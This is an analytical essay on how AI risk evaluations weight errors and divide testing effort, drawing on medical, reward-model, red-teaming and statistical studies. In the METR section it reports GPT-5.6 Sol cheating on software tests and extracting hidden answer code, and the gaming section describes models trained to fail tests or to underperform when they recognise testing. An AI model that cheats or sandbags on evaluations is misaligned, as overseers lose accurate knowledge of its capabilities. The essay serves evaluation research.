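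*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) introduces a medical benchmark with much steeper weights. Its 1,100 tasks consist of 100 cases in which a doctor asked a specialist for advice, plus ten variants of each. For each case, three physicians rated possible actions on a nine-point scale, where 9 means that leaving the action out could cause severe harm and 1 means that recommending it could. An automated grader then matches each AI system's advice to the rated actions.

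The main score combines precision, the weighted share of a system's recommendations that were appropriate, with recall, the weighted share of appropriate actions that it recommended. Mild, moderate and severe harms have weights of 1, 8 and 24. Suppose a case has seven appropriate actions, one in the severe category and six in the mild one. A system that misses only the severe action has a weighted recall of 20%, while a system that misses all six mild ones has 80%. Without weights, recall would be 86% and 14%, so the weights reverse how the two systems rank on recall.

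Wu and colleagues chose 1:8:24 by searching a grid for weights that gave stable rankings. They used Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement between rankings, to compare the ranking under each set of weights with the rankings under neighbouring sets. They took the lowest weights that reached a tau of 0.95, at which two rankings put about 97.5% of pairs of systems in the same order.

A stable ranking shows that small changes to the weights make little difference, but it does not show that a severe harm is 24 times as bad as a mild one. Suppose one system makes a single severe error and another makes 30 mild ones. If a severe error counts 24 times as much as a mild one, the second system has the worse total, 30 against 24. If it counts 1,000 times as much, the first is far worse, 1,000 against 30. Rankings also become stable when the top weight is so large that only severe errors matter, and they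 are stable under any weights if the same systems do best at every level of severity. To measure harm, the weights would have to come from evidence about patients, such as how many years of healthy life they lose on average to each kind of error.

The weights also apply only within a case, because the final score is an unweighted average over the cases. A system that misses the only appropriate action in a case has a recall of zero for that case, whether the omission could cause mild or severe harm. An evaluation that averaged several threat pathways equally would have the same problem, because a pathway to minor harm would count as much as a pathway to catastrophe.

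The most informative results don't depend on how many mild harms are taken to equal a severe one. Depending on the system, between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases had advice that could cause severe harm, compared with 37% for a hypothetical adviser that recommended nothing. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. Wu and colleagues caution that the rates describe their selected cases and do not estimate how often patients come to harm.

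### Severity labels are noisy

Models with the same error rate can also differ in how severe their errors are. Wang (2026), in *ERRORQUAKE*, asked 21 openly available language models 10,000 factual questions and had other models grade the answers from 0 (correct) to 4 (fabricated). Wang then used a formula from earthquake research to estimate how quickly errors become rarer as severity rises. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B both got 58.6% of the questions wrong, but with each extra point of severity, errors became about 4.5 times rarer for DeepSeek and 13 times rarer for Ministral. The fitted formula therefore implies that a larger share of DeepSeek's errors are severe.

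It is unclear how often models with similar error rates differ in the severity of their errors. Wang reports that, based on human scoring, 85 of the 210 pairs of models had similar error rates but clearly different severity patterns. However, the human raters scored only 15 of the 21 models, which is enough for only 105 pairs, so the figure of 85 is hard to interpret. With automated graders, the count was 31, and it ranged from 7 to 58 depending on how Wang combined the graders' scores. When Wang reduced the severity scale from nine levels to five, the new ranking of the models was almost unrelated to the original.

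Wang also tested whether small errors predict large ones by using each model's errors on easy questions to forecast its severe errors on hard ones. The forecast was too low by a factor of more than 1.5 for 17 of the 21 models, and never too high by that much. This suggests that developers who hope to predict rare disasters from common minor failures would tend to underestimate the risk, at least when the severe cases are also the harder ones.

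Severity weights make labelling mistakes affect evaluation results more. In NOHARM, an action counts as severe only if all three physicians rate it severe. Otherwise it drops one level, so a single dissent cuts its weight from 24 to 8. If each physician independently recognised a severe action 90% of the time, 27% of severe actions would lose two-thirds of their weight. Requiring unanimity keeps doubtful cases out of the severe category, but evaluators who worry most about missing severe actions might prefer a majority vote.

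Researchers in other fields have found that severity is hard to label consistently. *Beyond Prompts* (2026), a study of machine translation, found that human and AI evaluators often noticed a major error but rated it as minor. Participants in *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?* (2025) ranked types of error in image descriptions differently from participants in an earlier study, and judged colour errors more severely when they could see the picture.

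The severity of an error can depend on context even when only one character is wrong. *Equal CER, Unequal Damage* (2026) weights the mistakes that software makes when it reads scanned text. Knowing which character replaced which explained only 39% to 58% of the variation in severity, and much of the rest depended on the line in which the mistake occurred. A fixed weight for each type of error would miss the effect of the line, just as a fixed weight for step C would miss its dependence on A and B.

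### Weights tested against a later result

None of these benchmarks compared its weights with later harm. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, where "harm" means damage to a model's training. They studied reward models, which score a language model's answers so that training can make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually judge a reward model by its ranking accuracy, the share of examples in which it gives the best answer the highest score.

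Some ranking mistakes do little damage. Training mostly makes answers more likely if they score above the language model's current average, and less likely if they score below it. Suppose a reward model scores a bad answer 0.3 and a better one 0.2. If the average is 0.5, training makes both answers less likely, so the mistake hardly matters. If the average is 0.1, training may favour the bad answer. Harm-aware accuracy counts the mistake only in the second case.

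Some reward errors help training. In one simulation, the best answer had a reward of 1, but a mediocre answer with a reward of 0.8 was much more likely at the start. Training on the correct rewards concentrated on the mediocre answer and stalled there. Wrongly giving that answer a reward of −1 led training directly to the best one.

Shang and colleagues then trained four language models with each of 13 reward models and checked which accuracy measure best predicted the improvement. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted improvement better than plain accuracy did, and choosing a reward model by harm-aware accuracy usually lost less of the possible improvement. But the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. With 13 reward models, even a correlation of 0.4 has a 95% interval from roughly −0.2 to 0.8. The better evidence is that harm-aware accuracy mostly kept its advantage across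 language models and datasets. The study also measured the "true" quality of the answers with another reward model rather than human judges.

In the same study, the researchers tried a second weighting, which gave less weight to examples with answers that the language model rarely gives. In theory, errors about those answers should hardly affect training, but the weighting did not consistently help. Weights derived from a risk model could also be well supported in theory and fail to help in practice, and nobody has enough records of severe AI harm to check them similarly.

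### Three estimates for one model

How evaluators classify a failure can affect results far more than a weight of 2 or 3. In June, the evaluation organisation METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes with a 50% success rate. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, and on one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

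| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although the model's behaviour is the same in every row. Cheating had this much influence partly because it affected the long tasks that determine the result. When METR excluded the attempts with cheating, it had no data for several of the most informative long tasks. Only five of the 228 tasks were designed to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*.

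How to score attempts in which a model cheats depends on what the evaluator wants to predict. An evaluator who wants to know whether the model can do a software project as instructed should count cheating as failure, as METR normally does. For an evaluator concerned about hacking, scoring cheating as failure could hide a danger, because a model that finds and exploits a flaw in its test environment has shown a relevant skill. Both evaluators should check what kinds of task would be lost before excluding these attempts.

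METR published all three estimates but did not consider any of them robust. It concluded from the long-term trend and other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. That conclusion assumes that a model's score on one test is a good guide to its ability on another, an assumption that also supports the argument for equal weights.

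### The case for equal weights

An evaluator who combines several test scores may do nearly as well by weighting them equally. The psychologist Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, compared several ways of combining information about people to predict an outcome. This table gives the correlation between prediction and outcome in three of the examples:

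| Outcome | Human judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, on new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychiatric diagnosis | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Students' first-year grades | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Professors' later ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Only the sizes of the random weights were random. The researchers chose the direction of each one (higher test scores should predict higher grades, for example). Fitted weights are chosen to best predict the outcome in one set of data, so chance patterns in that set can distort them. They clearly beat equal weights only for the diagnoses, which had data on 861 patients and 11 test scores. Dawes estimates that fitted weights need at least 15 or 20 observations per variable to do better than equal ones. By that rule, an evaluator with ten capability scores would need at least 150 to 200 cases with known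 outcomes, and no such record exists for severe AI harm.

Researchers inferred experts' intuitive weights from their predictions, and those weights did worse than equal ones in every study. Dawes concludes that experts are good at choosing what to measure but bad at combining the measurements. This is a reason to be wary of asking a panel how important each capability is. It is a weaker objection to weights from a risk model, because there experts estimate each step and a formula combines the estimates.

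Wainer's *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models* (1976) showed mathematically that using equal weights can lose little predictive accuracy. Suppose several uncorrelated test scores, all on the same scale, predict an outcome, and each score's true weight w is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75. Using 0.5 for every score loses (w − 0.5)² of the outcome's variance per score, which averages 1/48. (Wainer printed 1/96 because of an averaging error.) With three scores, the true weights would explain about 81% of the variance on average, and equal weights would explain about 6 percentage points less.

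The largest weight in this calculation is at most three times the smallest. In the abstract pathway, C's weight is 4.5 times A's, or about 20 times when a regulator squares the derivatives to grade forecasts. NOHARM's largest weight is 24 times its smallest. The theorem therefore doesn't show that equal weights would do nearly as well in these cases.

An evaluator can still rank models well with equal weights if the capabilities are strongly correlated. Suppose the evaluator scores many models on A, B and C, on a common scale, and adds the scores using either equal weights or the derivatives 0.12, 0.18 and 0.54. If the three scores are uncorrelated, the two totals have a correlation of 0.83. If each pair of scores has a correlation of 0.8, the correlation between the totals rises to 0.98, and the choice of weights hardly affects the ranking.

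There is limited evidence on how closely dangerous capabilities follow one another. In Apollo Research's back-test, general capability was closely related to the precursor scores but much less so to the scheming scores. Correlations are also likely to be lower among the newest models, which regulators most need to compare, because these models are more alike in general capability than a mixture of old and new ones. If the correlation of 0.8 arises because both scores depend on general capability, and the variance in general capability is a tenth as large among new models, the correlation among those models would be about 0.29.

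### When equal weights fail

Remus and Jenicke objected that research on equal weights ignored the costs of different mistakes. Dawes replied that most social decisions are comparative, such as choosing the best students from a list of applicants, so a good ranking is what matters. But a capability threshold requires the developer to decide whether a particular model is too dangerous. If every model became twice as dangerous, the ranking and its correlation with danger would not change, but more models would need stronger safeguards.

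An average of scores is also a poor measure of absolute risk when every step is necessary. With the average fixed at the abstract pathway's 0.57, the probability of completing the whole pathway can range from 0, if one step is impossible, to 0.18, if all three steps are equally likely to succeed. A developer whose threshold is a 0.1 probability of completion could not tell from the average whether the model exceeded it.

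The average can still be useful for ranking models. If the steps' chances of success are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the average correlates at 0.85 with the pathway's probability. Dawes describes a similar result from an experiment in which the true value of a shape was a sum of products of its features. An equally weighted sum of the features correlated at 0.97 with that value. The average is most misleading for models with uneven skills, such as one that is excellent at two steps and very poor at the third. Such models would be rare if capabilities rose together, but the bottleneck matters most for them.

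Equal weights also require that a higher score always predicts more harm. This holds for a step that only attackers need. For a skill that helps defenders as much as attackers, it might be unclear whether a higher score predicts more harm or less, and Wainer advises dropping any variable whose direction is unknown. Dropping the skill would give zero weight to a capability that might be dangerous, so the evaluator should model its effects on attackers and defenders separately.

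Sometimes no weights are necessary. Dawes describes a dispute over which ammunition the Denver police should use. Policymakers chose the criteria, ballistics experts rated each option, and equal weights settled the choice because the policymakers could not agree on others. Even without weights, ruling out every option that was worse than another on one criterion and no better on the rest left only eight. An AI evaluator can use the same test. If one model is at least as good as another at every step of every pathway, it is at least as dangerous in that respect under any non-negative weights.

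### Nominal weight and actual influence

A test's influence on the result can be very different from its assigned weight. Suppose an index gives equal weight to two uncorrelated tests, and models' scores have a standard deviation of 20 points on the first and 2 points on the second. The first test accounts for 99% of the variance in the index, so it almost entirely determines the ranking. For this reason, Dawes insists on putting variables on a common scale before weighting them equally.

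Tests that overlap have more influence on an index than unrelated tests, even when all scores are standardised and equally weighted. Suppose an index has three such tests. Two measure almost the same skill, with a correlation of 0.9, and the third is unrelated to both. Either of the first two on its own explains 75% of the variance in the index, while the third explains only 21%. An evaluator who adds another test of a skill the index already measures therefore reduces the influence of every unrelated test.

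A test also loses its influence on rankings, whatever its weight, when all the models score about the same on it. Cybench, for example, can hardly separate the best models any more. An evaluator can find a test's actual influence by calculating how much of the variation in the index the test explains, or by removing the test and seeing how much the ranking changes.

But a capability that doesn't affect how models rank may still matter greatly for absolute risk. If every model had a 0.2 chance of success at some capability C, C could not affect their order. An evaluator who then stopped testing C would have no warning if the next model did much better at it.

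## How should testing effort be divided when errors matter unequally and the weights are uncertain?

An evaluator should run the most tests where an error would change the estimate of harm most and where results vary most. If the weights might be wrong, the evaluator should divide the tests more evenly, though not equally. The evaluator should also reserve some tests for capabilities that the risk model leaves out.

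### The statistical price of unequal weights

Suppose a test has 100 items, of which ten have a weight of 24 and ninety have a weight of 1. The ten heavy items have 73% of the total weight, so the weighted score depends mostly on ten results. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted items that would give an equally precise score. It comes from the survey statistician Leslie Kish, whose formula appears in *balance* (2023), a paper on software for weighting survey data:

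(Σw)² / Σw² = 330² / 5,850 ≈ 19.

For a model that gets about 20% of items wrong, the 95% margin of error grows from 8 percentage points to 18. The formula assumes the weights are unrelated to the errors and that all items have equally variable results.

The precision is low because the test has few heavy items. If the evaluator writes 73 items of the heavy kind and 27 of the light kind, and still gives the two kinds 73% and 27% of the total weight, every item has the same weight and the effective sample size is 100 again. It is therefore better to choose the weights before writing the test.

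### Dividing tests among A, B and C

The same idea applies to the abstract pathway. *TS-Neyman* (Morikawa, Pervin and Kim, 2026) describes a rule that the statistician Jerzy Neyman published in 1934 for surveying a population in groups. The estimate is most precise when the number sampled from each group is proportional to the group's size multiplied by the standard deviation of results within it. For a threat pathway, the derivative replaces the group's size, and the standard deviation of a single pass/fail test is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the chance of success.

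| | Derivative | Standard deviation of one test | Product | Share of tests | Tests out of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step A | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.036 | 11% | 32 |
| Step B | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.088 | 26% | 78 |
| Step C | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.216 | 63% | 190 |

Compared with 100 tests of each step, this allocation reduces the variance of the pathway estimate by about 31%. An evaluator who used equal shares would need about 433 tests in total for the same precision. The rule is for estimating the probability of the whole pathway. Someone who only wants to know whether AI helps with a particular step needs a different calculation, and might still start with B because its effect is easier to detect.

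The best allocation also depends on how the steps combine. Benkamra, Terbeche and Tlemcani (2012), in *An allocation scheme for estimating the reliability of a parallel-series system*, derive the rule for machines in which some parts must all work and others have backups. The least reliable parts need the most tests when every part is necessary, but the most reliable parts do when any one part is enough. In the second case, the shares for A, B and C happen to reverse exactly, to 63%, 26% and 11%.

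If tests have different costs, Morikawa and colleagues divide each product by the square root of the cost. If a test of C costs four times as much as a test of A or B, C's share of the tests falls from 63% to 47%, but those tests account for 78% of the spending.

To estimate uplift as a difference, evaluators also have to test people without AI help. By the same rule, about 74% of all tests should go to people with AI help, because an error about them changes the estimate more. An even split would give a less precise estimate.

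Evaluators can also test complete attempts at the pathway. If the chance of completing the pathway equals the product of the success rates of its three steps, testing each step 100 times estimates that chance with 42% lower variance than 100 complete attempts. But the actual chance may differ from the product. *Advances in Data Combination, Analysis and Collection for System Reliability Assessment* (2007) represents this difference as a bias term and notes that engineers also have to reduce their uncertainty about it. Evaluators should therefore test some complete attempts, even though testing single steps looks more efficient.

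### Learning from a pilot

The rule requires standard deviations that evaluators do not know in advance. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory behind AI evaluations, proposes that the evaluator first ask the model each question a few times to estimate how much its performance varies, then use the estimates to divide the remaining budget.

This method can badly misallocate tests when the pilot is small. If the evaluator tries C five times and its true chance of success is 0.2, there is a 33% chance that every attempt fails. The estimated standard deviation is then zero, so C gets no more tests, although it should get more than any other step. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) cites earlier work showing that noise from a small pilot can make this method less efficient than dividing the tests equally. In Morikawa and colleagues' experiments, rules that treated the pilot's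 estimates as exact could have more than ten times the error of the ideal allocation.

Their own method allows for uncertainty about each group's variance. Before each test, it draws a plausible variance for every group at random, then picks the group where another test would reduce the total variance most. A group with few results sometimes gets a high draw, so the method keeps returning to it. On a set of online comments, this reduced the mean squared error by roughly 7–14% compared with dividing the tests equally among the groups.

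*Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) also found modest gains when it used a smaller model's uncertainty to predict which questions would have variable results. The method's mean squared error was about 84% of the error from choosing questions at random, compared with 91% for giving each group of questions an equal share of the tests. An evaluator with little pilot data therefore loses little accuracy by starting with equal shares and adjusting them gradually.

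### Errors that more tests do not remove

A better allocation reduces sampling noise, but not the error from under-elicitation or a bad proxy. Suppose weak elicitation makes C look like 0.15 when it is 0.2. The pathway estimate is then too low by 0.027, however many tests the evaluator runs. With 300 tests, the standard deviation from sampling noise is about 0.024 with equal shares and 0.020 with the best allocation. Once the bias is included, the best allocation reduces the typical error by only about 7%.

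If the evaluator instead spent half the budget on better elicitation, and this removed the bias, the remaining 150 tests would give a typical error about 17% lower than 300 biased tests. Evaluators rarely know the size of the bias, but they can run a few tests with much stronger elicitation and compare the results with those of ordinary tests before deciding how to spend the rest of the budget.

### Gaps in what the tests cover

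Evaluators also have to decide which tests to build for later, more dangerous AI models. Bova and colleagues model how gaps in testing lead to two failures. Bias is an estimate of danger that is too low, and lag is the time between an AI model crossing a threshold and the tests detecting it.

In the paper's illustration, danger runs from 0 to 10 and the threshold is 5. If the tests' sensitivity is 0.5 throughout, the chance that they still have not detected the crossing when danger reaches 10 is exp(−0.5 × 5), or about 8%. If sensitivity falls to 0.1 above a danger level of 6, because nobody has built the harder tests, the chance rises to exp(−0.5 × 1 − 0.1 × 4), or about 41%. The bias also grows quickly above 6.

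The average lag can be misleading because it counts only the crossings that the tests detect. If danger rises by one unit per period, the average lag falls from 1.5 periods to 1.27 when the harder tests are missing, because many crossings that would have had a long lag now go undetected. A regulator should therefore ask for the chance of a complete miss as well as the average lag.

Bova and colleagues discuss two main causes of these gaps. The first is competition, which gives developers a reason to keep evaluations short and invest less in new tests, so a suite that works well at first can fail once models outgrow it. The second is uncertainty about how capabilities develop. If danger rises suddenly after a long period of slow growth, evaluators who relied on the earlier trend will have built the wrong tests.

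Evaluators who test only near their current estimate of danger will aim too low if that estimate is already too low, and the bias will build up. If they test only around the threshold, they may miss models approaching it and have no response ready. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing each period's budget between tests near the current frontier and tests for more severe dangers. They also argue that starting late requires more investment in less time.

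This advice is reasonable, but the model does not show how to split the budget in practice. Bova and colleagues could not work out the sensitivity of real evaluations from published results. They also acknowledge that the greatest risks may come from combinations of capabilities, which would require several related scales of danger instead of one.

### How many trials a rare harm needs

Even a good allocation may leave too few tests for rare harms. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how many independent trials with no harmful outputs an evaluator needs to support a given claim about the harm rate, which is the share of trials in which the model produces a harmful output.

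| Claim supported by a result with no harmful outputs | Harm rate of 1% | Harm rate of 0.1% | Harm rate of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model with this rate would produce such a result less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| The odds of this rate, compared with half of it, fall tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| The same odds fall a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 items, which is enough for all three claims about a harm rate of 1% but for none of them at 0.1%. A model with a 0.1% harm rate would have a 59% chance of producing no harmful output on AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 prompts.

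Kaur also connects the number of trials to how bad each mistake is. If releasing an unsafe model is L times as bad as an unnecessary delay, the odds that the model is unsafe have to fall below 1/L before release. In the earlier cost-loss example, a miss was 19 times as bad as a false alarm, so L is 19. If the developer started with even odds between harm rates of 1% and 0.5%, it would need 585 trials with no harmful outputs. If it started with a 20% probability of the higher rate, it would need 310.

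The number of trials needed depends much more on the rarity of the harm than on the severity of a miss. Starting from even odds, raising L from 10 to 100 increases the requirement at a 1% harm rate from 458 trials to 915. Making the harm ten times rarer instead increases it from 458 to 4,602. A regulator can therefore be strict about severe misses when the harmful output is fairly common, but for very rare outputs even a lenient standard may require too many trials to be practical.

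These numbers assume independent trials, but many test prompts are variations on a few templates. If prompts come in groups of 25 and results within a group have a correlation of 0.1, the effective sample size is only about 29% of the number of prompts. Matching the 2,995 trials in the table would then take roughly 10,000 prompts. More prompts also do not help if they are the wrong kind. Kaur points out that a clean result on the test prompts places no limit on the harm rate in real use unless there is evidence connecting test results to real use.

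For rare harms, evaluators should look for tests that better distinguish dangerous models from safe ones. Suppose a red-team campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. One failed campaign then divides the odds that a model is dangerous by nine. The same reduction would take about 4,400 ordinary prompts at a harm rate of 0.1%. If the campaign instead succeeds against 85% of safe models, a failure divides the odds by only 1.5. To estimate the success rate against dangerous models, evaluators need a model known to have the dangerous capability. They must also count a whole campaign as one trial, because its prompts are not independent when the tester learns from each one before writing the next.

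### When the weights are wrong

Small mistakes in the weights make an allocation only slightly less efficient. If the evaluator's weight for C is 25% too low, the variance of the pathway estimate is only 2% higher than it could have been. If the weight is 50% too low, the variance is 12% higher. Disagreements between experts about a single number may therefore matter less for dividing tests than for estimating harm.

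A mistake about how the steps combine can do far more damage. An evaluator can calculate each allocation's regret under several rival risk models. Regret is how much higher the allocation's variance is than the lowest possible under that model. This table uses three structures from earlier: all steps are necessary, a second route also needs A, or any one step is enough.

| Shares for A, B and C | Regret if all are necessary | Regret if a second route needs A | Regret if any one is enough | Worst case |
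|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11%, 26%, 63% | 0% | 79% | 309% | 309% |
| 38%, 18%, 44% | 32% | 0% | 46% | 46% |
| 63%, 26%, 11% | 309% | 119% | 0% | 309% |
| Equal shares | 44% | 11% | 44% | 44% |
| 39%, 22%, 39% | 37% | 1% | 37% | 37% |

Each of the first three rows shows the best allocation under one risk model. The last row shows the allocation with the smallest worst-case regret. It is not much better than equal shares, but both are far safer than relying completely on the first or third risk model.

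Other research has also favoured more equal allocations. *Designing Experiments Informed by Observational Studies* (2021) divided 1,000 simulated trial participants among 30 subgroups. The allocation that minimised worst-case regret was much closer to equal shares than one that trusted the earlier data. Its average loss was 3.6% lower than when trusting the data and 1.6% lower than with equal shares. The rule in *Minimax-Regret Sample Selection in Randomized Experiments* (2024) likewise reduces the influence of the weights and takes more people from small groups. *When and How to Pilot* (2026) limits the worst case to possibilities that a pilot has not ruled out, and reports the largest regret that remains. An evaluator could report the same figure to show readers how much depends on the choice of risk model.

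Another approach is to minimise the worst-case variance itself. *Target-Weighted Neyman Allocation* (2026) shows that, in its setting, this means using the best allocation for the least favourable set of weights. In an example with three possible sets of weights, *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) found that this reduced the largest margin of error by about 7% compared with the best design made for a single set, although one of the sets had almost no influence on the result.

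Minimising the worst variance could be a problem when the rival risk models have very different variances. In the example with A, B and C, an evaluator who did this would ignore the possibility that any one step is enough, because the variance is fairly small under that risk model. Minimising the worst regret would give that possibility more influence. But any worst-case method can give too much influence to an implausible risk model, so evaluators should include only risk models that some informed expert would defend.

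### Omitted capabilities and moving bottlenecks

These methods assign no tests to a capability that is missing from every risk model, so the evaluator has to reserve some tests for such capabilities. Reserving 10% of the budget increases the standard error of the main estimate by only about 5%, and reserving 20% increases it by about 12%. This small loss of precision is a good reason to reserve some tests, although no formula can determine how many, because nobody knows how much harm an unlisted capability could cause.

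The evaluator could use the reserve for complete attempts at the pathway, open-ended red teaming, and occasional tests of steps that experts assumed were easy. If one of these reveals a new route to harm, the evaluator should recalculate the allocation.

The evaluator should also recalculate the shares when a bottleneck moves. When a later model raises C to 0.9, as in the earlier example, the best shares become 22%, 55% and 22%. Keeping the old allocation would make the variance 73% higher than necessary, while equal shares would make it only 21% higher. Each step needs at least a few tests for every new model, or evaluators may not notice that the bottleneck has moved.

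A regulator can reallocate tests as results come in, but should keep the weights for grading forecasts fixed so that they do not reward exaggeration.

### Gaming the weights

Developers who know the weights can tell which results to manipulate. A developer that wants a low risk estimate could train its model to fail the kinds of test used for C, the step with the largest weight. A developer could also neglect low-weight capabilities because it expects few tests of them.

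Some responses to the weights are desirable. If a developer removes the model's ability to help with C, the actual risk falls along with the estimate. A response is gaming if the model only learns to fail the test and users can still get the same help by asking another way.

Keeping the weights secret would make gaming harder, but then outsiders could not check whether the weights were wrong or favoured a particular company. The weights might not stay secret for long, because a developer with a similar risk model could calculate roughly the same ones, and could infer others from where the regulator concentrates its tests.

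A better solution is to publish the weights and the reasons for them but keep the test items secret. Kaur recommends that independent bodies hold unpublished tests under controlled access, and that evaluators register their sampling strategy and decision criteria in advance. These proposals are meant to address the overuse of public tests and conflicts of interest, but they would also make it harder to exploit known weights.

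Even a small number of unpublished tests can expose gaming. Suppose a developer has trained its model to succeed at C only 5% of the time on familiar tests, when its real rate is 20%. The regulator reserves 30 of its 300 tests for unpublished versions. The model has about a 75% chance of succeeding on at least five of these. If its real rate were 5%, that chance would be less than 2%. This method would not work if the model could recognise that it was being tested and underperform on the new versions too.

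Regulators should also check how they reward evaluators. Bova and colleagues suggest that funding tests unlikely to reduce bias or lag may be a sign of perverse incentives. For example, if a regulator paid for each completed test, evaluators could earn more by running hundreds of easy tests of A than by building one good test of C.
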